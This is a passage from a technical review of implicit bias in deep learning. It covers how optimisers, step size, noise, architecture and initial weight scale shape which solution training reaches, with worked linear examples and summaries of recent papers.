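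Real training runs seem unlikely to reach this limit. Each round of the standard polynomial multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.44, so five rounds multiply it by about 485. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the update is therefore close to linear only when the gradient is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the logistic loss and inputs of length 1, the theorem also requires a step size below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adam has a similar constant, which Gronich and Vardi left out for this reason. An earlier analysis of Adam without momentum kept the constant and found a bias towards maximising the Euclidean margin. Theorems about infinite training time can therefore give different answers for the same optimiser, depending on whether they include a constant that has almost no effect over most of a practical run.

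### Different margins and new data

A wider margin in some norm does not by itself imply better predictions. In *From Geometry to Generalization*, Kim, Song and Yun (2026) compared optimisers on a linear classifier with many classes, where each class is a spherical Gaussian cloud around its own centre. In the best classifier for this data, each class's weight vector points towards that class's centre. An optimiser that rescales each class's row of the gradient to the same length finds these directions. Adam's weight vectors instead tend towards the signs of the centre's coordinates, about 37 degrees from the best direction, and Muon evens out the singular values of the matrix of centres. All three fit the training data, but in high dimensions row scaling is strictly more accurate on new data. With unit-size noise in the test data, the ratio of Adam's error rate to that of row scaling grows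 roughly like e^(0.09d) in d dimensions.

However, the ranking depends on the data. Kim and colleagues also constructed clouds of data points stretched along the coordinate axes, and Adam can perform better on these. Randomly rotating the whole dataset reverses the result again, although it makes the problem no harder or easier. Adam's measure of length is tied to the coordinate axes, so it helps when those axes are meaningful.

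Experiments on small networks also show that the result depends on the optimiser. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a linear network with seven input formats and seven output formats on one simple task, mapping four numbers to four vectors. Each input format had its own encoder and each output format its own decoder, with a shared middle layer between them. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and a simplified Muon both brought the training loss to zero, but only the network trained with SGD gave correct answers for the pairings left out of training. Its middle layer used about four directions, the number the task needs, while the network trained with simplified Muon had memorised each pairing separately.

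They attribute the difference to the order of learning. From small starting weights, gradient descent on a two-layer linear network learns the strongest singular direction of the data first, then the next, so it passes through simple solutions before complicated ones. The simplified Muon learns all the directions at the same speed. When a small transformer was trained to count in steps around a cycle of eight numbers, it again generalised to a counting step absent from the training data when trained with SGD, but not with Muon.

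Learning the strongest feature first can also do harm. Dragutinović and colleagues added to each handwritten digit a single pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested the networks on digits without it. With a faint pixel, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer and did better than Muon, but with a bright pixel it learned the pixel first and did worse. They chose all of these tasks to expose a difference, and none used a model close to practical size.

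At larger scale, the differences are harder to find. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained language models of 124 million to 4.5 billion weights on the same stream of web text with six optimisers, including Adam and Muon, and compared their losses on thousands of batches of held-out text. In the smallest models, Muon's loss was about 0.07 lower than Adam's on nearly every batch, so the same passages were easy or hard for both models. The gap was similarly steady for the other optimisers, and for models with different activation functions or moderately different widths. It varied between batches when the training data changed from web text to academic papers or source code, even with the same optimiser. Yet the models' weights and internal features grew steadily less similar during training.

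This is strong evidence against a large effect of the optimiser on ordinary text. However, the comparison used averages over batches, which can hide differences between individual predictions. Agreement was also weaker on academic papers and code, and absent on random strings of tokens. The differences in the small-network experiments likewise appeared on inputs unlike the training data.

Other work on language models suggests that the choice of optimiser has some lasting effect. *Nexus* (2026) reports that Muon raised the average score of a 3-billion-weight model on eight tests from 37.1% to 39.4%, and attributes the gain mainly to lower training loss. But a third training method scored about as well as Muon with nearly the same loss as Adam, so models with similar loss can still differ in ability. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that fine-tuning with Muon works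 less well if the model was originally trained with Adam, and vice versa. The proposed explanation is that the two optimisers produce differently structured weights, with the singular values of the attention matrices more evenly spread under Muon.

### Step size

The step size can affect the solution even when the update rule stays the same. Near a minimum, the loss in any one direction is approximately ½λz², where z is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A gradient step of size η multiplies z by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights move away. The largest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness. Unless gradient descent lands exactly on a minimum, it can settle there only if the sharpness is below 2/η.

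In the linear model of the running example, the sharpness is 5 everywhere, so the step size must be below 0.4 but does not affect which solution training reaches. In a network that predicts u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, the sharpness depends on the weights. At a fitting solution it is (u₁² + v₁²) + 4(u₂² + v₂²), which is at least 2|w₁| + 8|w₂|, where w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂. The minimum sharpness is therefore 18 for the function with weights (1, 2), 14 for (3, 1) and 10 for (5, 0). With a step size of 0.15, the sharpness limit is about 13.3, which rules out the first two functions and allows the third. For the new input (2, 1), this moves the prediction from 4 or 7 towards 10.

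Most theory before 2021 assumed step sizes small enough for the loss to fall at every step. According to Min and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues showed that year that practical step sizes are typically orders of magnitude larger. At these step sizes, the loss jumps up and down but still falls over longer periods, a regime called the edge of stability. Damian and colleagues later explained that training does not diverge because the overshooting itself moves the weights to where the loss is flatter.

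One of the examples in the review, L = e^(−a)b², shows this. The loss is a valley along the line b = 0, with sharpness 2e^(−a), so it gets flatter as a increases. With a step size of 1.2, the sharpness limit is about 1.67. If training starts at a = 0 and b = 0.5, the sharpness is 2, so b overshoots to −0.7 and the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.36. But the same step raises a by ηe^(−a)b², which is positive on both sides of the valley and grows with the distance from b = 0. After two steps a is about 0.74 and the sharpness about 0.96, and after a third the loss is below 0.003. With a small step size, a would have moved much less and training would have ended in a sharper part of the valley.

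### Noise

Random batches don't change the limit of gradient descent on a linear model, but they can change the limit of sign descent, because the average of the batch gradients' signs can differ from the sign of the full gradient. Suppose one entry of the gradient is 3 on one batch and −1 on each of two others. The average is positive, so sign descent on the full gradient lowers that weight, but sign descent on the separate batches lowers it once and raises it twice.

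Li and colleagues constructed a dataset on which steepest descent with random batches and no momentum fails to classify the training examples correctly. Momentum averages the gradient over many batches before the sign or spectral step, which brings the method close to the full-data margin. Larger batches or longer averaging bring it closer still. With one example per batch and no momentum, steepest descent can end at a fundamentally different solution. Batch size and momentum therefore affect which solution Adam-like and Muon-like methods reach.

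In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) studied a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, trained by SGD with weight decay and a little extra Gaussian noise at each step. They took the width to infinity, then the training time to infinity, and then the noise to zero. In this limit, the infinitely many neurons line up along a finite number of directions, so a finite network could compute the same piecewise linear function. If P is the number of ways a flat boundary can split the training inputs into two groups, there are at most 2P − 1 directions. For ten points in general position in the plane, the bound is 91.

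The proof requires a different kind of noise from the kind random batches produce, and weight decay is an explicit penalty, so the bias is only partly implicit. The result describes any limit that such networks approach, but does not show that they approach only one. For thousands of images, the bound is far too large to be informative. However, unlike earlier results of this type, this result holds for almost any training data and does not require small starting weights.

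Good generalisation in image classification does not appear to need the noise of random batches. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 using the whole dataset at every step. With randomly altered copies of the images, it reached 95.67% accuracy, as good as a carefully tuned SGD run. To remove the remaining randomness, they also prepared a fixed dataset ten times the original size, on which SGD reached 95.20%. Full-batch training on this dataset reached only 88.44%, even when run for longer, so batch noise did help. But limiting the size of the gradients and adding an explicit regulariser replaced nearly all of that benefit, raising accuracy to 95.11%.

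### Is flatness the explanation?

Large steps favour flat minima, and many researchers have proposed that flat minima generalise better. The argument goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s. If the loss hardly changes when the weights change slightly, the weights need only be specified approximately, so the network has a short description and is simple in that sense.

*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) recounts the best-known objection to explaining generalisation by flatness, which Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017. One can change the sharpness as much as one likes without changing the function. For example, the product network with u₁ = v₁ = √5 and the other weights at zero computes 5x₁ and has a sharpness of 10. With u₁ = 10 and v₁ = 0.5, it still computes 5x₁, but its sharpness is 100.25. The two networks make the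 same predictions, so sharpness alone cannot explain how well either generalises. Defenders of the explanation can reply with measures that allow for rescaling, or point out that training does not visit arbitrary rescaled weights. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the explanation depend on more than flatness.

More recent results count against the simple claim that flat minima generalise better. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that even in convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, a flat minimum can have a large error on new data while a sharp one does as well as possible. A minimum found by an algorithm designed to seek flatness can also have a large error on new data. In large experiments, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay and data augmentation often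 led to sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy on new data. They argue that sharpness depends on the function the network has to learn, since a tight decision boundary requires a loss that changes quickly.

The amount of training data also affects the result. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compared minima found by training on small and large datasets, measuring the sharpness of each minimum on the small dataset. The minima from the larger datasets were sharp by this measure, but they generalised better than any of the flat minima found with the small dataset.

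## The second position: the architecture selects the solution

In the image-classification and language-modelling experiments described so far, changing the optimiser usually had little effect on performance on ordinary new data. One would expect this if the architecture made some functions far easier to reach than others, whichever optimiser was used. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that this bias is the main reason networks generalise.

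### From weights to functions

A network with weights θ computes a function f_θ. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the mapping from θ to f_θ the parameter-function map. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. It depends on the architecture and the distribution of the weights, but not on any training data or optimiser. Researchers usually compare functions only on a fixed list of inputs, so two networks count as computing the same function if they give every input on the list the same label.

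Two architectures that can compute the same functions may have different priors over them. If the weights of the linear model in the running example are drawn from a standard normal distribution, w₁ lies within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. The product network can compute the same functions, but its w₁ is the product of two such random numbers, u₁ and v₁, and lies within 0.1 of zero about 22% of the time. Random product networks are therefore more likely than random linear models to give an input almost no weight.

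For nonlinear networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the prior by sampling. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, almost all of which the network can compute. Some functions came up many times in a sample of ten billion random networks, whereas there would almost certainly have been no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common had a probability of slightly over 1%. If this formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of this size can confirm at most ten of them.

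All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten their tables of 128 outputs. The result hardly changed when the weights came from other distributions. Valle Pérez and colleagues also argue that once a network is large enough to compute every function, adding more weights should barely alter the prior, which would explain why very large networks do not overfit. They had to estimate the probabilities indirectly for a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, but the more probable labellings were again simpler, with fewer images close to a decision boundary.

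### Why common functions have short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) used it to derive a bound for any computable map with finitely many inputs. For a network, the map's inputs are weight settings and its outputs are functions.

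Given the map, a short program can run through all the inputs and list every output x with its probability P(x). It can then give each output a binary code word of about 1 + log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so that common outputs get short ones. An output with probability 1/1024, for example, gets about 11 bits. The code word and the program together describe x, and K(x) cannot exceed the length of any description of x, apart from a constant. If the map itself also has a short description, this gives

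P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + constant).

No algorithm can compute K(x) in general, so Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate K̃(x) from a compression algorithm. Their practical bound is P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b), where a and b depend on the map but not on x. The map must be nonlinear, with many outputs and far more inputs, and its outputs must not be mostly pseudorandom, like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look incompressible. The bound worked well for systems as different as RNA folding and a model of financial trading.

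The bound is only an upper limit, however, and a map that made every output equally likely would also satisfy it. Evidence that networks favour some functions over others therefore has to come from sampling. A map can also strongly favour some outputs without favouring simple ones. Dingle and colleagues tested a map built from a random 32 × 32 matrix, in which fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for over half of the inputs, and found no tendency towards simple outputs. A random matrix has no short description, so the argument does not apply to it. The tendency appeared when they used a matrix with a simple pattern instead.

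A simple function may also have a low probability, since there is no matching lower limit. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* partly fills this gap by showing that outputs with probabilities far below the upper limit come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so the combined probability of these outputs must be small. There is still no general rule for which systems favour simple outputs, according to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*.

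### Weakening the preference

Early evidence that this preference helps networks generalise was limited, because researchers could not weaken the preference and see whether generalisation suffered. ReLU networks favour simple functions almost regardless of the scale of their random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, avoided this problem by using tanh, an S-shaped activation function. A deep tanh network with large enough random weights enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which its preference for simple functions is weaker.

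They trained ten-layer tanh networks on functions of seven binary inputs, using 64 of the 128 inputs for training and the rest for testing. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose uniformly among them did no better than chance. The networks' starting weights had a spread σ of either 1 or 8. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 fitted the training data as well as those with σ = 1 but made many more errors on the test inputs. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with σ = 1 learned simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

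The networks with σ = 8 were still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each function falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity, which is roughly what they found for σ = 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), a random network is about a thousand times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 50.

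They also discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a set complexity. As they raised this limit above the complexity of the target, the uniform learner made steadily more errors, but the networks with σ = 1 were hardly affected. A strong enough preference for simple functions can thus have the same effect as a limit on complexity.

To check that the prior was responsible, Mingard and colleagues multiplied it by (1 − ε)ᵐ, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random training examples. The product predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions fairly well for both values of σ. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights and more layers also made tanh networks generalise worse, but those networks were too large for the same calculation. A larger σ changes both the prior and the starting point of gradient descent, but not the architecture.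 The successful prediction suggests that the prior was the main cause for the Boolean functions, but the image experiments cannot separate the two effects.

### Guess and check

With a prior that favours the right functions, a network would generalise well even without an optimiser. Guess and check is a learning procedure that repeatedly draws random weights until they fit every training example. Berchenko (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) each argued that it generalises well on simple targets, as described by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*.

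Suppose that random weights compute the target function with probability p. The target fits every training example, so guess and check stops at the latest when it draws the target, which takes 1/p guesses on average. It therefore tries only about 1/p functions, however many the network can represent. A function with error rate ε on new data fits m independent training examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any of about 1/p functions with at least this error rate passes the test is then at most about e^(−εm)/p. To keep this below a small number δ, it is enough to have

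m ≥ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

The number of examples needed grows with log(1/p), and the number of weights does not appear in the formula. If p is one in a million, about 170 examples are enough for an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence. For the average function of seven binary inputs, p is 2⁻¹²⁸ and the formula gives about 920 examples, more than seven times the number of possible inputs (128).

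Valle Pérez and colleagues used a more careful version based on PAC-Bayes theory, which replaces p with the probability that a random network fits the whole training set. With 10,000 training images sorted into two classes, it gave an upper bound of 13.4% on the error of a convolutional network on handwritten digits, where the actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5% and the actual error 32.0%, which is barely informative when guessing gives 50%. But unlike Rademacher complexity, which is the same for real and scrambled labels, the bound rose with the actual error as they scrambled more of the labels, because random networks are much less likely to produce scrambled labels than real ones.

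The argument holds only if p is reasonably large, and p depends on how well the target suits the architecture. Pakman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Teney and colleagues found that most of an architecture's weight space corresponds to functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. A target of a different complexity would have a small p. Nobody knows the true p for a task such as recognising photographs.

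Applying the conclusion to ordinary training requires another assumption, since guess and check would need an impossible number of draws to fit thousands of images. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the weight settings that fit the data. Chiang and colleagues proposed the related volume hypothesis in 2022, which holds that most of the volume of fitting weight settings consists of settings that generalise well. According to Peleg and Hein, Chiang and colleagues concluded that the architecture is mainly responsible for generalisation and the bias of SGD is a secondary effect. Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the preference for simple functions, because whether a solution generalises depends on the target as well as the network. Experiments that compare guess and check directly with SGD have produced conflicting results.

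### Does SGD behave like random sampling?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the further premise by comparing two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. The first is the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at f. The second is the probability of getting f by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit S. This second probability is the Bayesian posterior, P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the prior probability that a random network computes f and P(S) is the probability that it fits S. Since P(S) is the same for every f, the posterior ranks the fitting functions as the prior does.

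In the linear model of the running example, gradient descent and random sampling agree exactly if the starting weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Gradient descent brings w₁ + 2w₂ to 5 and leaves 2w₁ − w₂ at its random starting value. Random sampling keeps only the weights that already satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Since 2w₁ − w₂ is statistically independent of w₁ + 2w₂, it has the same distribution in both cases. Either way, the predictions for the new input (2, 1) average 4, with a standard deviation of about 1.34. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Matthews and colleagues that establishes this agreement for linear regression in general. In this model, gradient descent is a way of sampling from the posterior, so it makes no sense to ask whether gradient descent or the prior is responsible for the solution.

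Nonlinear networks have no such guarantee. Mingard and colleagues trained a million fully connected networks on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones, and recorded how each network labelled 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but the same few dozen accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. The two probabilities for each of these labellings typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The probabilities also correlated well for Adam and other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. Adding max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch, made the most accurate labelling more probable under both Adam and random sampling.

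Mingard and colleagues approximated the random sampling with a Gaussian process, to avoid drawing sets of weights until a set fitted 10,000 images. A Gaussian process matches random networks exactly only if their layers are infinitely wide. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, they needed a second approximation, and the agreement was looser. They could use at most 100 test images, because doubling that number would roughly square the number of networks they had to train. Peleg and Hein object that an infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier found close agreement between a Gaussian process and random networks with 784 units per layer, but they could check this directly on only ten images.

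The agreement also weakened when 20% of the training labels were random. The trained networks then had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for random sampling. The labellings that both methods found made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under training. Training therefore often produced functions that random sampling would almost never produce.

Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks generalise at all, which they explain by the prior, from how to make a network that already generalises do better. The optimiser's contribution is small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it can still matter to someone using the network. In their experiments, raising Adam's batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error on digits from 1.13% to 2.67%. The 2025 paper on tanh networks gives the optimiser a larger role, suggesting that biases it introduces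 are probably behind much of the recent progress in large language models.

### The same functions, a different preference

The architecture can also influence the solution through its effect on gradient descent. This is clearest in linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, so they can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares fully connected linear networks with convolutional ones whose filters span the whole input. Both can compute every linear function, so any difference between their solutions can't be due to a difference in what they can represent.

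In two-class classification, gradient descent leads fully connected linear networks of any depth to the separator with the widest ordinary margin. With one convolutional layer and an output layer, it tends instead towards a separator built from few frequencies. Any list of weights is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its Fourier coefficients are the amounts of each wave. Gradient descent on this network minimises the total size of these coefficients under the same margin constraints, which tends to make many of them exactly zero.

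This happens because the architectures need weights of different sizes to compute the same function. In both, gradient descent favours a small sum of squared weights. In the product network, which Gunasekar and colleagues call a diagonal network, the smallest value of u₁² + v₁² that gives u₁v₁ = w₁ is 2|w₁|. A small sum of squared weights therefore means a small |w₁| + |w₂|, which favours solutions that ignore an input entirely. A convolution multiplies each Fourier coefficient separately, so a convolutional network behaves like a diagonal network applied to frequencies. A fully connected network with L layers can compute w with squared weights that sum to L‖w‖^(2/L). This sum is smallest when ‖w‖ is smallest, so gradient descent favours the same solution as it does in a plain linear model.

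The table applies these results to two-layer networks and the single input (1, 2) with the label +1. The last two columns give the labels each network would assign to new inputs.

| Linear network | What gradient descent minimises | Limiting separator | (3, −1) | (−3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Length of w | (0.2, 0.4) | +1 | +1 |
| Diagonal | Sum of absolute weights in w | (0, 0.5) | −1 | +1 |
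| Convolutional | Total size of Fourier coefficients of w | (1/3, 1/3) | +1 | −1 |

With only two inputs, the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients sum to √2 times the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|. The convolutional network trained with gradient descent therefore reaches the same separator as a plain linear model trained with sign descent, so changing the architecture has the same effect here as changing the optimiser.

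Adding convolutional layers strengthens the preference for few frequencies but makes the minimisation problem non-convex, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that gradient descent reaches a point satisfying the problem's first-order condition. They also assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle on fixed directions. Their networks have a single output, and real convolutional networks use filters much smaller than the image, which may change the preference. The architecture also affects finite training. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) plots the paths of fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks that start out computing the same linear function, and the paths diverge during training in both regression and classification. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) adds that gradient flow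 on fully connected linear networks favours weight matrices of low rank, even though the networks compute the same widest-margin separator.

These results support the second position in that the architecture changes the solution while the optimiser, the data and the available functions stay the same. They don't support the stronger claim that the optimiser is secondary. Gunasekar and colleagues themselves attribute much, perhaps most, of a deep network's inductive bias to the optimisation algorithm, and the bias towards small squared weights comes from gradient descent. Sign descent keeps the largest single weight small instead. In the diagonal network, the separator with the widest margin by that measure is (1/3, 1/3), which uses both inputs equally, whereas gradient descent finds one that ignores the first input.

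## The third position: the initial weights select the solution

The initial weights don't affect the limit of a linear classifier, but they do affect the solution in regression, as the running example showed when training started from (3, 0) instead of (0, 0). In a network whose weights multiply one another, the initial weights can also change the kind of solution that training tends to reach. Two copies of such a network may both predict zero for every input before training, then learn different functions from the same data with the same update rule, only because one began with larger weights. Weights from earlier training can bias the solution in far more specific ways than the scale of random weights can.

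### The neural tangent kernel

The effect of scale is easiest to see by following how a gradient step on one training example changes the predictions for other inputs. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and ∇f(x) the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. With squared error, a step of size η on an example with input x′ and target y′ moves the weights by η(y′ − f(x′))∇f(x′). To a first approximation, the output for another input x then changes by

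η (y′ − f(x′)) K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel, named in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). In the linear model ∇f(x) is just x, so K(x, x′) = x·x′. K is 5 between the training input (1, 2) and itself, and 4 between (1, 2) and the new input (2, 1). Each step therefore raises the prediction for (2, 1) by four fifths as much as it raises the prediction for (1, 2). When training has raised the prediction for (1, 2) from 0 to 5, the prediction for (2, 1) has risen from 0 to 4, which is also the minimum-norm solution's prediction.

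In most networks the gradient depends on the current weights, so K changes during training. In the lazy regime, K hardly changes before the network fits its data, so the network behaves like a linear model with the fixed features ∇f(x), which is a kernel method. Training then reaches the function closest to the initial one among those that fit the data, where the measure of distance depends on K. In the rich regime, K changes substantially because the network's internal features adapt to the data.

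Jacot and colleagues proved that fully connected networks become lazy as their hidden layers grow infinitely wide. Their networks divide each layer's sums by the square root of the number of incoming units. In a wide layer, each unit needs to change only slightly, because many small changes add up in the output. In the limit, K stays constant during training and is the same for every random draw of starting weights. It depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. K also determines the order in which the network learns different parts of a function.

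This only partly supports the third position. The scale of the initial weights helps determine the kernel, but so does the architecture. The particular random draw affects only the network's initial function, part of which remains in the trained network's predictions for new inputs.

### Why large starting weights make training lazy

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that a network of any width, not just an infinitely wide one, becomes lazy if its starting weights are large enough and its starting output stays bounded. Multiplying the starting weights of a homogeneous k-layer network by λ multiplies the gradient of its output by λ^(k−1), so the weights have to move only 1/λ^(k−1) times as far to fit the data. Since the weights are also λ times larger, they move only 1/λᵏ times as far relative to their own size. The gradients, and therefore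 K, change by a similarly small proportion. In a two-layer network, doubling the starting weights cuts their relative change to about a quarter.

The starting output would normally grow by a factor of λᵏ too, and the weights would have to move a long way to correct it. To avoid this, researchers pair each unit with a copy that has the same starting weights but contributes to the output with the opposite sign, so the network initially predicts zero.

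Width affects training through the scaling of the network's output. In a two-layer network with m hidden units, one can multiply the sum over the units by 1/√m or by 1/m. Chizat and colleagues show that wider networks become lazier with 1/√m, which corresponds to the usual random initialisation. With 1/m, even an infinitely wide network keeps learning features. In their experiments with 100-dimensional inputs, test error stayed close to zero in wide networks with 1/m but grew with width in those with 1/√m.

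### The running example from lazy to rich

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved a small network in which the starting scale moves training smoothly from one regime to the other. With two inputs, it computes

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂,

so it can represent every linear function, with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². All four weights start at the same value α. They cancel in pairs, so the network predicts zero for every input whatever α is.

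Let r be the prediction minus the target, and train in infinitesimally small steps on the loss ½r². The weights then follow

duᵢ/dt = −2r xᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2r xᵢvᵢ.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. Write ν for −4 times the integral of r over training. Then uᵢ = α e^(νxᵢ/2) and vᵢ = α e^(−νxᵢ/2), which gives

wᵢ = α²(e^(νxᵢ) − e^(−νxᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ).

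For x = (1, 2) and y = 5, training stops when w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, that is, when 2α² sinh(ν) + 4α² sinh(2ν) = 5. This equation determines ν and therefore the solution.

| Starting value α | Solution (w₁, w₂) | Final value of u₂ | Prediction for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 10.05 | 4.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 1.56 | 3.89 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | 1.56 | 2.73 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 1.58 | 2.52 |
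| Limit as α goes to 0 | (0, 2.5) | 1.58 | 2.50 |

When α is large, a small ν fits the example. Near zero, sinh(νxᵢ) is almost equal to νxᵢ, so the weights are almost proportional to the inputs, as in the plain linear model. When α is small, ν has to be large, and sinh then grows exponentially. The weight on x₂ becomes so much larger than the weight on x₁ that it fits the example almost alone. As α approaches zero, the network approaches the sparsest fit, which ignores x₁.

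The kernel shows the same change. For this network, K(x, x′) = Σᵢ 4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)xᵢx′ᵢ, so uᵢ² + vᵢ² determines how heavily the kernel weights input i. With α = 10, neither u₁² + v₁² nor u₂² + v₂² changes by more than 0.01% during training. With α = 0.1, u₁² + v₁² grows about 8-fold and u₂² + v₂² about 120-fold.

Woodworth and colleagues also found what this network minimises when it has several training examples. Among all the solutions that fit, gradient flow reaches the one with the smallest value of

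Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α leads to the solution with the shortest w. For large z, q(z) is close to |z| log|z|, so as α goes to zero, the solution with the smallest Q becomes the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This difference can affect whether the network generalises. If only r of d inputs matter, the number of random examples needed grows like r log d in the small-α limit, but in proportion to d for the lazy solution.

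Q differs from the distance that the network's weights travel. In the linear model, gradient descent ends at the nearest fitting solution. But when Woodworth and colleagues calculated the nearest solution in terms of u and v, it matched the one gradient descent reaches only in the two limits. In between, as α shrinks, gradient descent's solution approaches the sparse limit much more slowly than the nearest solution does.

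The solution can approach the sparsest fit very slowly as α shrinks. In the running example x₂ is twice x₁, which gives the weight on x₂ a large advantage. If the input were (1.9, 2) instead, the sparsest fit would still be (0, 2.5), but starting at α = 0.1 would lead to about (1.12, 1.44). The weight on x₁ would not fall to 0.1 until α was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In general, α may have to be exponentially small in this two-layer network, while networks with three or more layers need only a polynomially small α. Very small values of α are also impractical because all-zero weights are a saddle point, and training takes longer to leave it the closer it starts.

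The relative sizes of the starting weights matter in the lazy regime too, but not in the limit of small starting weights. Suppose u₁ and v₁ start twice as large as u₂ and v₂. With large starting weights, the solution moves from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25), so the prediction for (2, 1) rises from 4 to 6.25. With vanishingly small ones, the solution is still (0, 2.5). This limits the third position, because the details of the starting weights matter least in the regime where the network changes most during training.

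### Lazy and rich training on images

Chizat and colleagues trained wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and then in the lazy regime, by multiplying the output by ten million. Test accuracy fell from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet and from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11. Linear methods with fixed features had reached 82% to 84%, so lazy training does not seem to explain why convolutional networks work well. However, the lazy networks classified only 55.0% and 61.0% of the training images correctly. Much of the gap therefore arose because the networks did not fit the data in the time available, rather than because they reached a worse solution among those that fit.

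Woodworth and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on handwritten digits. They multiplied the standard starting weights of a network with 5,000 hidden units by different factors, tuned the learning rate for each, and trained every network to 100% accuracy on the training set. The test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more. Training only the output layer and leaving the hidden layer random gave 2.7%. In all their experiments on nonlinear networks, the standard scale lay just outside the lazy regime. They suggest that this scale is a compromise, since networks with smaller starting weights may generalise better but are harder to train.

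### Learning one rank at a time

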